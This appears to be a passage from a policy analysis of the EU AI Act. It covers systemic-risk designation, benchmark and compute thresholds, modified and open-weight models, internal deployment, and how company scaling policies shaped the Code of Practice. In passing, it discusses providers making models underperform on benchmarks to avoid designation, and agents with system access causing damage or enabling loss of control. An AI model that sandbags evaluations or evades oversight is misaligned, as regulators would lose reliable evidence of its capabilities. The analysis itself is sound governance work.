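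After an alert from the panel, the Commission may use its investigative powers to assess the matter, once it has informed the AI Board. It does not have to use them, so the panel cannot force an investigation or a designation. The European Commission's *Recital 163* is a little firmer and describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations".

Article 52(4), on designation, mentions only alerts on the first ground, a concrete risk, although the second ground, that a model meets the conditions for the category, would be the more natural reason to designate it. This mismatch probably makes no practical difference, because the Commission can treat an alert on the second ground as information and then designate the model on its own initiative.

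A provider that disagrees with a designation can request a reassessment six months after the decision at the earliest. Article 52 requires the request to contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The provider could probably argue that the most advanced models have become more capable, since designation depends on equivalence to them. The Commission must take the request into account but doesn't have to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

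Designated models belong on the public list of models with systemic risk, along with models covered by the compute presumption. As of late 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published this list or designated any model, and no qualified alert has become public. The panel could still have issued an alert, since it sends alerts to the AI Office and doesn't have to publish them. The missing list is harder to explain, because some models are so clearly above the 10^25 threshold that naming them would hardly reveal a trade secret.

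### Measuring capability and reach

Annex XIII lists criteria for the Commission to consider but does not explain how to measure them. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, commissioned work on measurement from a pool of 15 external experts and published six studies in October 2025. The European Commission (2025) presented them as scientific groundwork for implementing the Act, but the studies do not state the Commission's position. Two of them directly concern designation.

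Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, want to replace the impression that a model is "about as good as the best" with a number. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a varied basket of benchmarks. The example uses MMLU-Pro (knowledge questions from many fields), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), the most difficult level of MATH, and HumanEval (programming).
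2. Collect the scores of more than 30 models and put each benchmark on a common scale.
3. Apply principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. The authors interpret this combination as general capability.
4. Pick a reference model and use its score as the threshold.

With each benchmark expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1, the example gives:

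Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The reference model in the example, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scores 0.99. To match that after the subtraction of 5.25, a model needs 6.24 points. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 84.0% on MMLU-Pro and 71.5% on GPQA-diamond, which together contribute about 4.5 points. R1 would therefore pass with only about 40% on each of the other two benchmarks, and it would surely do better than that. By this test, R1 has high-impact capabilities, even though it was trained with a third of the threshold compute.

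The result depends heavily on the reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the enforcement authority and mention o1 as another possibility. In DeepSeek's own comparison, R1 scored a few points below o1 on GPQA-diamond, so it might have fallen just short with o1 as the reference. Statistics can be used to rank models, but someone still has to decide how low a model can rank and still count as one of "the most advanced".

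The paper suggests testing models in stages to save effort. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would be ruled out, and one that passes would then need 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on the MATH questions. Only the remaining models would go through the whole basket, which could also include software engineering and machine learning tasks. The percentages are illustrative.

A provider could try to avoid designation by making its model underperform on benchmarks. The proposal describes this as unlikely on ordinary question sets, because it specifies in detail how to run them. It also argues that reputation should deter cheating in general, since companies use these benchmarks to show their models' abilities and customers may take a low score as a sign of a bad model. Under the proposal, the authority's results would count if they were clearly better than the provider's using the same method.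 Reputation is a weaker deterrent for a provider that publishes no benchmark results, or that cares more about avoiding the obligations in Article 55 than about its ranking.

The method's age is a bigger problem. The paper recommends updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months, and it said in 2025 that HumanEval might no longer separate the best models. The testing instructions also don't specify how long a model may think before it answers. For a model like V4-Pro, which has several levels of reasoning effort, that setting can change the score considerably.

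The second study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, through an app or an API (the interface by which other software calls the model). Under its proposal, providers above a certain size would report monthly user counts to the authority. Monthly users are a better measure than the annex's registered users, because many people register once and never return.

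The paper argues that a widely used model could cause harm at scale even if it is not at the frontier. A chatbot with a political slant may influence each user only slightly, but across millions of users the effect on public debate could be large. The same goes for gender stereotypes, cultural bias and false information about subjects such as climate change. The paper accepts that reach alone does not plausibly lead to a catastrophe, but considers these smaller harms almost certain to be happening already.

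They conclude that using reach is legally feasible. Two recitals support this conclusion, one of which mentions a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high capabilities. But the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) weighs against it, and a recital cannot overrule an article. A designation based on reach alone would therefore be open to challenge in court. The resulting duties would also fit somewhat poorly. Of the four risks that every signatory of the Code must assess, harmful manipulation covers part of the concern, but the other three have little to do with a popular, mildly biased chatbot.

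### Is training compute a good proxy?

In 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small new models kept outperforming larger, older ones. Developers also gained a lot from better data and from methods used after training, neither of which is captured by a count of training operations.

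In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that regulators should use training compute only as a first filter, to pick out models for a closer look. A company can calculate compute before training, outsiders can roughly check it, and a high threshold exempts developers who can't afford an expensive training run. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to test the selected models directly, and did not want compute to determine which safeguards a model needs.

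Both sides accepted that compute is an imperfect filter. They disagreed, in effect, about how many capable models it would miss. There is now much more evidence on this than in 2024.

R1 was the first prominent example of a modest amount of reinforcement learning lifting a model close to the frontier, in this case one trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Later in 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had put more effort into training a smaller model to reason. This weakens the case for ranking models by compute. It matters less for using the 10^25 FLOP threshold as a first filter, since both GPT models are very likely above it.

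The comparison between V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash casts more doubt on the threshold as a filter. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek reports that the newer base model matches the older one in knowledge, reasoning and coding and does 5% to 10% better on held-out tests. The newer model took less than half the compute to pre-train, and the two papers came out only a few months apart. These are DeepSeek's own tests, and it concedes that the model still trails much larger ones on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. But if a developer can halve the compute needed for a given ability this quickly, models with that ability can go from the edge of the threshold to well below it within one product cycle.

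Distillation has a similar effect. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released several smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families that it had fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples, most generated with R1. It reported that one with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on various benchmarks. The small models got much of their reasoning ability from R1 with very little extra compute, so their training compute was a poor measure of that ability.

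Compute spent at the time of use, or inference-time compute, doesn't count towards the threshold. V4-Flash took about a quarter of V4-Pro's pre-training compute. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, it reaches comparable results on reasoning tasks when given a larger "thinking budget" (more reasoning tokens before the answer). It still trails V4-Pro on knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks, where a model has to carry out many steps on its own.

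These results give some support to using compute as a measure of capability. Extra thinking can compensate for a small training run in mathematics, but apparently much less in factual knowledge, which is likely to matter for some of the worst risks, such as help with a pathogen. The method of Hobbhahn and colleagues also builds on earlier research that found a steady relationship between benchmark results and the logarithm of training compute. Compute still seems to be a fair guide among models trained at about the same time with similar methods, but it is a poor one across several years, and the Act's threshold dates from 2023.

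As a first filter, the threshold of 10^25 FLOP still catches the largest models, but it misses more and more models that would have been at the frontier a year or two earlier. Many of these should not be caught, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models.

### How much designation can repair

In principle, designation answers most of Hooker's objection. The Commission can consider what a model does, not just how much compute it took to train, and can designate a single model without changing the threshold for all the others. It can also remove a designation on reassessment if the frontier has advanced. However, designation can only add models to the category, so it doesn't help a provider whose mediocre model took a lot of compute to train.

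The standard of equivalence further limits designation below the threshold. R1 would have met that standard for a few months at most. V4-Pro is a doubtful case because it trails the frontier by a few months, even though it is far more capable than R1. The Commission would have to read "equivalent" broadly to designate models just behind the leaders, and a provider would have good arguments against that reading.

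Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, make the more basic criticism that there is no reason to treat large-scale discrimination or false information as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. They think Annex XIII still relies on that idea despite its longer list of criteria. They also worry about smaller systems deeply embedded in critical infrastructure, and about several models failing in the same way at once. Designation can't do much about the second problem, because the Commission designates one model at a time. They prefer the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which puts extra duties on any platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU. That test is easy to apply, but it would treat a harmless popular model the same as a harmful one.

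Providers have their own reason to dislike designation, since they can work out their compute in advance but can't predict how the Commission will weigh the seven criteria in Annex XIII. Carey argues that the Act's way of identifying systemic risk gives companies too little advance guidance, and this criticism applies more to Annex XIII than to the compute threshold.

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. The same staff also have to deal with the models already above the threshold. A few well-chosen designations a year seem realistic, but systematic testing of every model trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP does not.

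A capability score like the one in the JRC study would be more useful if the Commission used its power to supplement the compute threshold with benchmarks. Providers could run the cheap tests themselves, and the AI Office could reserve designation for unusual cases, such as a biological model trained with little compute or a company that underreports its results. At present, the AI Office has to notice a model like R1 while the model still counts as one of the most advanced.

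## Fine-tuned, open-weight and unreleased models

Meta trained and released Llama 3.1 405B, and DeepSeek did the same with R1, so it is clear who the provider of each model is and when the model reached the market. This is less clear when another company retrains a model or when the developer keeps a model for its own use. Open weights raise a different problem, because the provider loses control of the model on the day of release.

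### Retraining someone else's model

According to a recital of the AI Act, developers can modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models". The Act doesn't specify when a developer who does this becomes a provider. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk change significantly. Its indicative test is whether the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

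Suppose a software company in Lyon modifies a dense model with 300 billion parameters that was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The company becomes a provider if the modification uses more than 10^25 FLOP. By the formula C ≈ 6PD, where C is compute, P is parameters and D is training tokens, it could train the model on about 5.6 trillion more tokens before reaching that threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute. Fine-tuning the model on 10 billion tokens of legal texts would take 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of the threshold.

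If the company doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the cutoff at a third of the relevant threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is in the systemic-risk category and 3.3 × 10^22 if it is not. These are normally the lowest cutoffs that the one-third rule could give for a model in each group, so the modifier normally gains nothing from not knowing. The cutoff for the company in Lyon would fall by two thirds, so it has good reason to ask the original developer for the number.

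A company that becomes a provider by modifying an existing model has Article 53 duties only for the modification. It must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The company must then notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties. The guidelines don't explicitly limit those duties to the modification, and a company could hardly assess the risks of a modification separately from those of the model.

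According to DLA Piper, the new provider also gets no extra time to comply if the original model is old, and Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) largely agrees. A company that used 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify Llama 3.1 405B today would have to comply immediately, while Meta has until August 2027 for the original.

The one-third rule seems to leave it unclear who would have to notify the Commission when another company's further training pushes a model over the systemic-risk threshold. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train. If another company trained it further with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, the total would be 1.02 × 10^25, above the threshold. That company would not normally count as a provider, because it would have used only about a twentieth of the original compute, and DeepSeek would not have done the extra training.

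### Compute or behaviour?

The European Commission's FAQ presents the one-third compute threshold almost as a fixed rule and says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines treat the threshold as only indicative, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that other factors could also show a significant change. DLA Piper reports seeing institutions materially change an open-weight model's capabilities with small data sets and far less than a third of the original compute.

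The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that got much of its reasoning ability from R1 supports this. Even if each of DeepSeek's roughly 800,000 fine-tuning samples had 10,000 tokens, one pass through them would have taken about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the lowest fallback threshold.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), another Joint Research Centre study, proposes looking at how much the modified model's behaviour differs from the original's. A regulator could run both versions through the same tests and compare either their capability profiles or their answers to each question. Comparing answers can reveal more differences, because two models can have the same score but get different questions wrong.

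Such testing is expensive, so they also suggest proxies such as the fine-tuning method, the compute and the amount of data. They want experiments to establish how well these predict changes in behaviour. They don't propose a threshold because they regard that as a matter of law and policy. The one-third rule in effect sets a threshold for one of these proxies, compute. The Commission justifies it by the effects it expects such a modification to have and cites no experiments.

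A compute threshold lets a start-up work out before training whether it will become a provider. With a behavioural test, it would find out only afterwards, but the test could catch a fine-tune that used little compute and still made a model much better at helping with chemical weapons. It would probably make sense to use compute ordinarily and test behaviour when there is reason for suspicion. The Commission has room to do this because the compute threshold is "indicative".

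If a modification falls below the threshold, the original provider keeps most of the responsibility. The Commission set the threshold partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change systemic risk. This implies that the provider should often be able to foresee the effects of smaller modifications and include them in its risk assessment. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's API, the provider may count as the modifier because it still controls the weights.

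### When a new version is a new model

The one-third rule does not apply to a provider's changes to its own model. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin when the large pre-training run starts, and it treats everything the provider later builds on that run as the same model. Suppose a company pre-trains a base model in January, releases version 1 in June and uses reinforcement learning to produce version 1.5 in December. These all count as one model, however much compute the reinforcement learning took. If the company starts another large pre-training run for version 2, that run begins a new model.

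The Commission's April 2025 draft was stricter. A company's changes to its own model would have created a new model if they used more than a third of the original compute (Mason Hayes & Curran, *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*). The final test applies only to downstream companies (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025).

When successive versions count as one model, the provider does not have to start its documentation again for every update, but it must keep the documents current. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also assess the risks continuously, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. A much more capable new version therefore still needs a new assessment, although the Code requires less if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the signatory has already assessed.

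The broad definition benefits developers of models released before August 2025, because the Commission applies the August 2027 deadline for those models to their entire lifecycle. A company that released a model in July 2025 could add a year of reinforcement learning and, on this reading, keep the later deadline for a far more capable version. But a competitor that pre-trained a new model of the same ability would have to comply from its release. Version numbers do little to help outsiders tell which deadline applies, because developers often don't disclose which versions share a pre-training run.

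*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act rests on a tacit assumption that models have clear boundaries at deployment and fairly stable risks afterwards. Continuous assessment partly addresses this problem, but it works less well for agents, whose risks also depend on the tools and permissions other companies give them.

### Open weights and the limits of a recall

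R1 illustrates the open-source exemptions. DeepSeek released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, even commercially. As long as R1 stays outside the systemic-risk category, DeepSeek is exempt from the two documentation duties of Article 53 and from appointing a representative in the EU. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because the model's weights reveal little about that data.

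If the Commission designated R1, DeepSeek would lose all three exemptions and would also have to meet the Article 55 duties, which have no open-source exemption.

Llama 3.1 405B would not qualify for the exemptions even if it were below the compute threshold. Meta's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, and the European Commission lists such user limits among the terms that disqualify a licence. Restricting use to research or banning redistribution also disqualifies a licence. A developer may prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate unfairly.

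The developer also loses the exemptions if it makes money from access to the model, for example by charging for commercial use, or by offering the model only on its own website and showing visitors paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data in return for access also counts as payment, unless the data is used only to keep the model secure. The developer can still sell optional support.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request that a provider recall a model from the market. The provider of a closed model can comply by switching off access. DeepSeek could delete R1 from its own pages but not from other people's computers, where it runs without any connection to DeepSeek. The licence also lets people keep sharing their copies. If model repositories and cloud companies removed R1, it would be harder to find, but existing copies would remain.

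A provider of an open-weight model with systemic risk has to do most of its risk management before release, because it can't withdraw the model if someone later discovers a dangerous ability, or stop users from removing safeguards through fine-tuning. Such fine-tuning takes little compute, so the people who do it would rarely become providers with Article 55 duties. The original provider will also have trouble tracking serious incidents, because it doesn't see how people use their copies.

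### Putting a model on the EU market

A developer can place a model on the market without selling it. The Commission's examples include an API, a free download, a mobile app and a copy on a customer's own servers. A developer that supplies its model only outside the EU can still become a provider under the Act if a customer builds the model into a product for the EU market. The developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU. The customer then becomes the provider of the model.

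In one of the Commission's examples, a company places a model on the market even if the model has no outside customer, because the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and gives access only to its own staff. If the personnel office in Dublin uses the model to sort job applications, this affects the applicants' rights, and the model counts as placed on the market. If the company only tests the model before any use, Article 2(8) exempts the testing. How the Act applies is much less clear if the engineers use the model to write code and run experiments for the next model.

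### Do the duties apply to internal use?

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a preprint for the Cambridge Commentary, sets out competing readings of whether the Act covers models used only inside a company. The narrow reading relies on Article 2(1)(a). The Act applies to AI systems once a company places them on the market or "puts them into service", which includes supplying them for its own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On this reading, a company can use a model internally for any length of time without becoming its provider.

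Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, favours a broader reading. Engineers usually use a model through a system, such as a coding agent, that gives it tools and access to the company's computers. If the company puts that system into service for its own staff in the EU, the model inside it counts as placed on the market under one of the Act's recitals. Otherwise, he argues, the Act would cover internal systems built on weak, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

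The same recital exempts purely internal use, which counts against this argument, but it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The exemption also requires that the internal use not be essential to the company's product, which might be hard to argue if the company uses its model to build the next one. The broader reading therefore has decent support for models with systemic risk, but much of that support comes from a recital, which can't overrule an article.

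Companies could also invoke Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Another recital distinguishes this from product-oriented research. Pistillo draws the line by analogy with the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as taking place in controlled conditions and on a small scale. On this reading, a small model trained to study deception would be exempt, but a model that improves training for the company's next product would not. He concedes that scale is a doubtful test, because some purely scientific projects, such as those at CERN, are enormous.

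The broader reading also depends on where people use the model. If only engineers in San Francisco use it, it is hard to see how the company has put the system into service in the EU. The case would be stronger if staff in an EU office used it. California's SB 53 avoids this dispute by expressly requiring large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models.

### Why the Code covers development and use

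If a company eventually releases its model, the Commission considers that the Article 55 duties applied before the release. It expects providers to notify it before training if they know the model will cross the threshold, and to manage systemic risks from the start of pre-training. The Act can also be read more strictly, because it defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and a recital attaches the duties to that moment. On a strict reading, a company whose weights are stolen a month before release would not yet have breached its cybersecurity duty.

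The Code follows the Commission's approach. Under the measures that Pistillo quotes, a signatory may proceed with a model's development, release or use only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. The signatory must also describe how it uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. These provisions make sense because thieves can steal a model before its release, and an agent with access to a company's computers can do damage there even if the model has no outside customers. The period before release can also be long. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.

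A company that signs the Code commits itself to these steps, but the Code can't extend the Act to models outside its scope. If a company never released a model and used it only in the United States, the Commission would have difficulty showing that Article 55 applied.

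## How company scaling policies entered the Code

Before the EU had a code of practice, several AI companies had promised to define dangerous capabilities in advance and to stop if they couldn't make them safe. The Code's Framework, its tiers and its condition for proceeding all resemble those promises. The drafters acknowledged some of the borrowing, but for other parts the only evidence is the similarity of the texts.

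### Three policies and the Seoul commitments

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to test a model during training whenever the model's effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, and to pause if the model reached an AI Safety Level (ASL) for which the safeguards weren't ready. It also promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 models.

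OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI rated each risk as low, medium, high or critical. It would release a model only if every rating was medium or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing it only if none was critical. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, which defined "critical capability levels" at which a model could do severe harm without additional protection.

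Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI, several of which had no scaling policy yet. Each company promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below its thresholds. The companies chose the thresholds themselves, and no authority could enforce the promises. But the British and South Korean governments had organised the commitments, so the Code's drafters could cite an international text instead of one company's policy.

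### Who drafted the Code

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Nine of them wrote the safety and security chapter, led by the chairs Matthias Samwald (an AI researcher in Vienna), Yoshua Bengio, and Marietje Schaake (a former member of the European Parliament). The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists expertise and the absence of financial interests among the criteria for choosing the chairs and vice-chairs.

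Nearly a thousand stakeholders were due to discuss the first draft in the working groups, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024). The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft drew 354 and the second drew 336. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. One took place on 23 October 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025), three weeks before the first draft came out.

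The drafters published drafts of the Code on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025. In their statement in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs say they wrote for only about 5 to 15 providers. Most of the companies likely to be in that group had a scaling policy or had promised one at the Seoul summit, which probably made these policies a natural starting point.

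### The Framework and its tiers

The first draft already required a Safety and Security Framework covering continuous assessment, "best-in-class" evaluation and monitoring after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The draft also had "tiers of severity", and Mondaq's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reported that the drafters invited comments on which cybersecurity standards should apply at different tiers.

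The second draft went beyond the scaling policies by requiring tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". OpenAI's "high" and Anthropic's ASL-3 belong to different scales, so the companies would have had to align their systems. The AI Office could then have easily seen whether one company accepted more risk than another. The drafters dropped this requirement in the third draft because it conflicted with the freedom they had given companies to define tiers differently. They also made tiers mandatory only for four selected risks, after commenters objected that tiers don't suit every kind of risk.

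For each of the four, a company had to define at least one tier at which it considered the risk unacceptable, "particularly in the absence of appropriate safety and security mitigations". This is very close to the Seoul promise about risks that are intolerable "unless adequately mitigated".

The final text no longer mentions an unacceptable tier. Signatories must instead define tiers by capability, include at least one that the model hasn't reached, and explain how they use the tiers to decide what is acceptable. This is arguably closer to Anthropic's original policy, which defined its levels by capability and required the company to plan the next level early.

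The Framework became less detailed. Under the third draft, companies had to describe the safeguards for each tier "to the greatest level of detail possible" and explain how they might fail. In the final text, the Framework needs only a "high-level description" of the safeguards. The forecasts also became simpler. In the second draft, companies had to predict when their models would reach each tier, including tiers that described outcomes such as widespread economic damage. Commenters pointed out that outcomes are harder to predict than capabilities, and the drafters limited the forecasts to capabilities. In the final version, a company estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached.

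### The duty not to proceed

The second draft had a separate commitment on development and deployment decisions. In the third draft, the drafters merged it into the commitment on acceptable risk and worded it rather weakly. Companies would compare the risk with their criteria and use the result "to inform the decision" whether to proceed. If the risk was unacceptable, they had to take "appropriate steps", such as adding safeguards or withholding the model. For a model already on the market, they could also "otherwise address" the risk. At a minimum, they had to follow the steps in their own Framework.

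The final text is firmer, saying that signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must also act if they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. This turns the pause in Anthropic's policy and the last resort of the Seoul commitments into a general condition, although each company still decides what counts as acceptable.

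### Outside evaluation

Under the second draft, companies had to get an outside assessment before release unless the model was similar enough to an existing one. Commenters asked how much expertise, access and time an evaluator needed. Some also worried that the AI Office, which the draft named as a possible evaluator, would have to take part before every release.

The drafters answered most of these questions in the third draft. For example, evaluators needed a relevant doctorate or three years of experience, and 20 business days would be enough for most tests. A company could choose its own evaluators and refuse any who wouldn't protect its trade secrets. Because many commenters thought there were too few qualified evaluators, the duty would not start until 2 November 2025.

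The final text has no such grace period, but it keeps two exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is about as safe as a reference model, or safer. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out or have gone through the Code's full assessment. It can be another provider's, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A company can also do without outside evaluators if it searched early and found no one qualified, but it must then treat the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception could become a loophole if companies don't search very hard, although the suggested length of the public call for evaluators grew from two weeks to 20 business days.

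The drafters also changed the rules for testing after release. The second draft called for "non-restrictive access to deployed models", and the third called for a research programme with free API credits. The final Code requires companies to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer.

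### What the drafters acknowledged

The clearest evidence of borrowing concerns a minor requirement. Under Measure II.1.4 of the third draft, a company had to disclose whether outside actors, including governments, would influence its decisions about a model. The drafters wrote that this was "in accordance with existing international commitments such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments" and cited the exact paragraph. The same requirement is in Measure 1.1 of the final text, without the citation.

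The drafters also named "industry best practice" and providers' experience among their sources. Under the third draft, companies were to take other publicly available risk policies into account when updating their own. The drafters noted that publishing Frameworks and Model Reports was already common practice in the industry.

Article 56(1) of the AI Act gave the Code's drafters a legal reason to look at texts like the Seoul commitments. It requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it facilitates codes of practice. The article doesn't mention company policies, but the commitments fit that description well. DLA Piper lists alignment with international approaches among the principles of the first draft.

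Other similarities suggest that the drafters borrowed from company policies, but this is undocumented. The third draft gave "every two- to four-fold increase in effective compute" as an example of when to reassess a model during training. OpenAI's 2023 policy used a twofold increase and Anthropic's a fourfold one. The drafters cited neither, but a coincidence seems very unlikely. The four risks that every signatory must assess also resemble OpenAI's four categories, with harmful manipulation in place of persuasion and the broader loss of control in place of model autonomy. This is weaker evidence of borrowing, because Recital 110 of the Act already mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities and problems of control.

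Some of the ideas were also widely shared by then. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 safety measures with sources for each. For risk assessments before training, it cites documents by Anthropic and OpenAI, a British government paper and an academic article, all from 2023. A drafter could have taken the idea from any of these. The study came out on the same day as the first draft, and one of its co-authors, Rishi Bommasani, was a vice-chair of the transparency group. A note in the paper describes the study as entirely unrelated to his work on the Code.

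The study also surveyed 76 experts, few of them from industry. Between 51% and 78% of the experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that thresholds for intolerable risk would be effective. But the survey described thresholds set by a third party, whereas in the Code, as in the scaling policies, each company sets its own.

### Privileged access and fundamental rights

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two civil society groups that monitor lobbying, complained that providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants mostly had large online meetings and written comments.

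The Act gives providers a special role in drawing up a code. Under Article 56(3), the AI Office may invite them to participate, while civil society organisations, academics and others "may support the process". There were also practical reasons for the workshops. A voluntary code achieves little if the companies it addresses won't sign it, and those companies know the most about how they test their models. The chairs, who had no financial interest in the companies, kept control of the text.

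The drafters' notes show that providers had some influence on the Code. In the third draft, the drafters removed a separate assessment of whether companies were following their Frameworks, after "many stakeholders, in particular providers" had complained about paperwork. But the final text restored a check on adherence and made the condition for proceeding stricter. These changes suggest that the companies did not dictate the Code, though a process with equal access might still have produced a different one.

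The second complaint was that the drafters had demoted risks to fundamental rights. The first two drafts included large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks. In the third draft, the mandatory list had only four entries: cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Discrimination, child sexual abuse material, and risks to privacy and freedom of expression moved to a second list, "for potential consideration". Companies had to assess a risk on this list only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities and they could reasonably foresee their model posing it. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also protested.

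The drafters replied that they took these risks seriously but that the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act, the Act's own rules on AI systems and other laws dealt with them better. They could also rely on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, since much weaker models can discriminate too. The critics could point to Recital 110, which lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that international approaches have identified.

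The final text is a compromise. It keeps the same four mandatory risks, but companies must now consider the second list too. They must compile possible risks under five headings (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole), analyse them, and identify which are systemic. The examples they must draw on now include public mental health and the concentration of power. The description of harmful manipulation also mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights.

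A company therefore has to consider discrimination, but it can conclude that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and take no further action. It doesn't have that option for cyberattacks or pathogens. The critics won a requirement that companies consider risks to fundamental rights, but not that they manage those risks in every case.

### New duties and calls for delay

Companies complained that the Code demanded too much. The law firm Freshfields observed in *EU AI Act unpacked #19* that the first draft "introduces new obligations not included in the AI Act". Outside evaluation is one example. Article 55 requires adversarial testing but doesn't specify who must do it, and a recital mentions internal and independent external testing as alternatives. A company that did all its own testing could therefore comply with the Act but not with the Code. Meta later refused to sign partly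 because it thought the Code went beyond the Act.

A defender of the Code can fairly answer that detailed guidance on four short duties will always contain things the law doesn't spell out, and that companies may comply in another way. But that freedom is limited, because the AI Office will probably compare any alternative with the Code. The drafters accepted part of the criticism. In the third draft, they deleted a duty to document the number of a model's users because the Act didn't require it. They also limited the publication of Frameworks and Model Reports to cases where it is necessary to assess or reduce risk.

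Other critics wanted more time. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers by Henry Papadatos, who had given feedback on the Code, mentions a letter in which 46 chief executives asked for a two-year pause on the duties for general-purpose models. The US government had also pushed back against the Code, and in June 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called for the Act to be paused.

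They had a point about the timetable. The Act required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, but the final text came ten weeks late, only about three weeks before the duties began to apply. The Commission refused a pause, but it could not enforce the duties for another year, and companies had already seen most of the Code's main elements in the drafts.

### What the scaling policies had lacked

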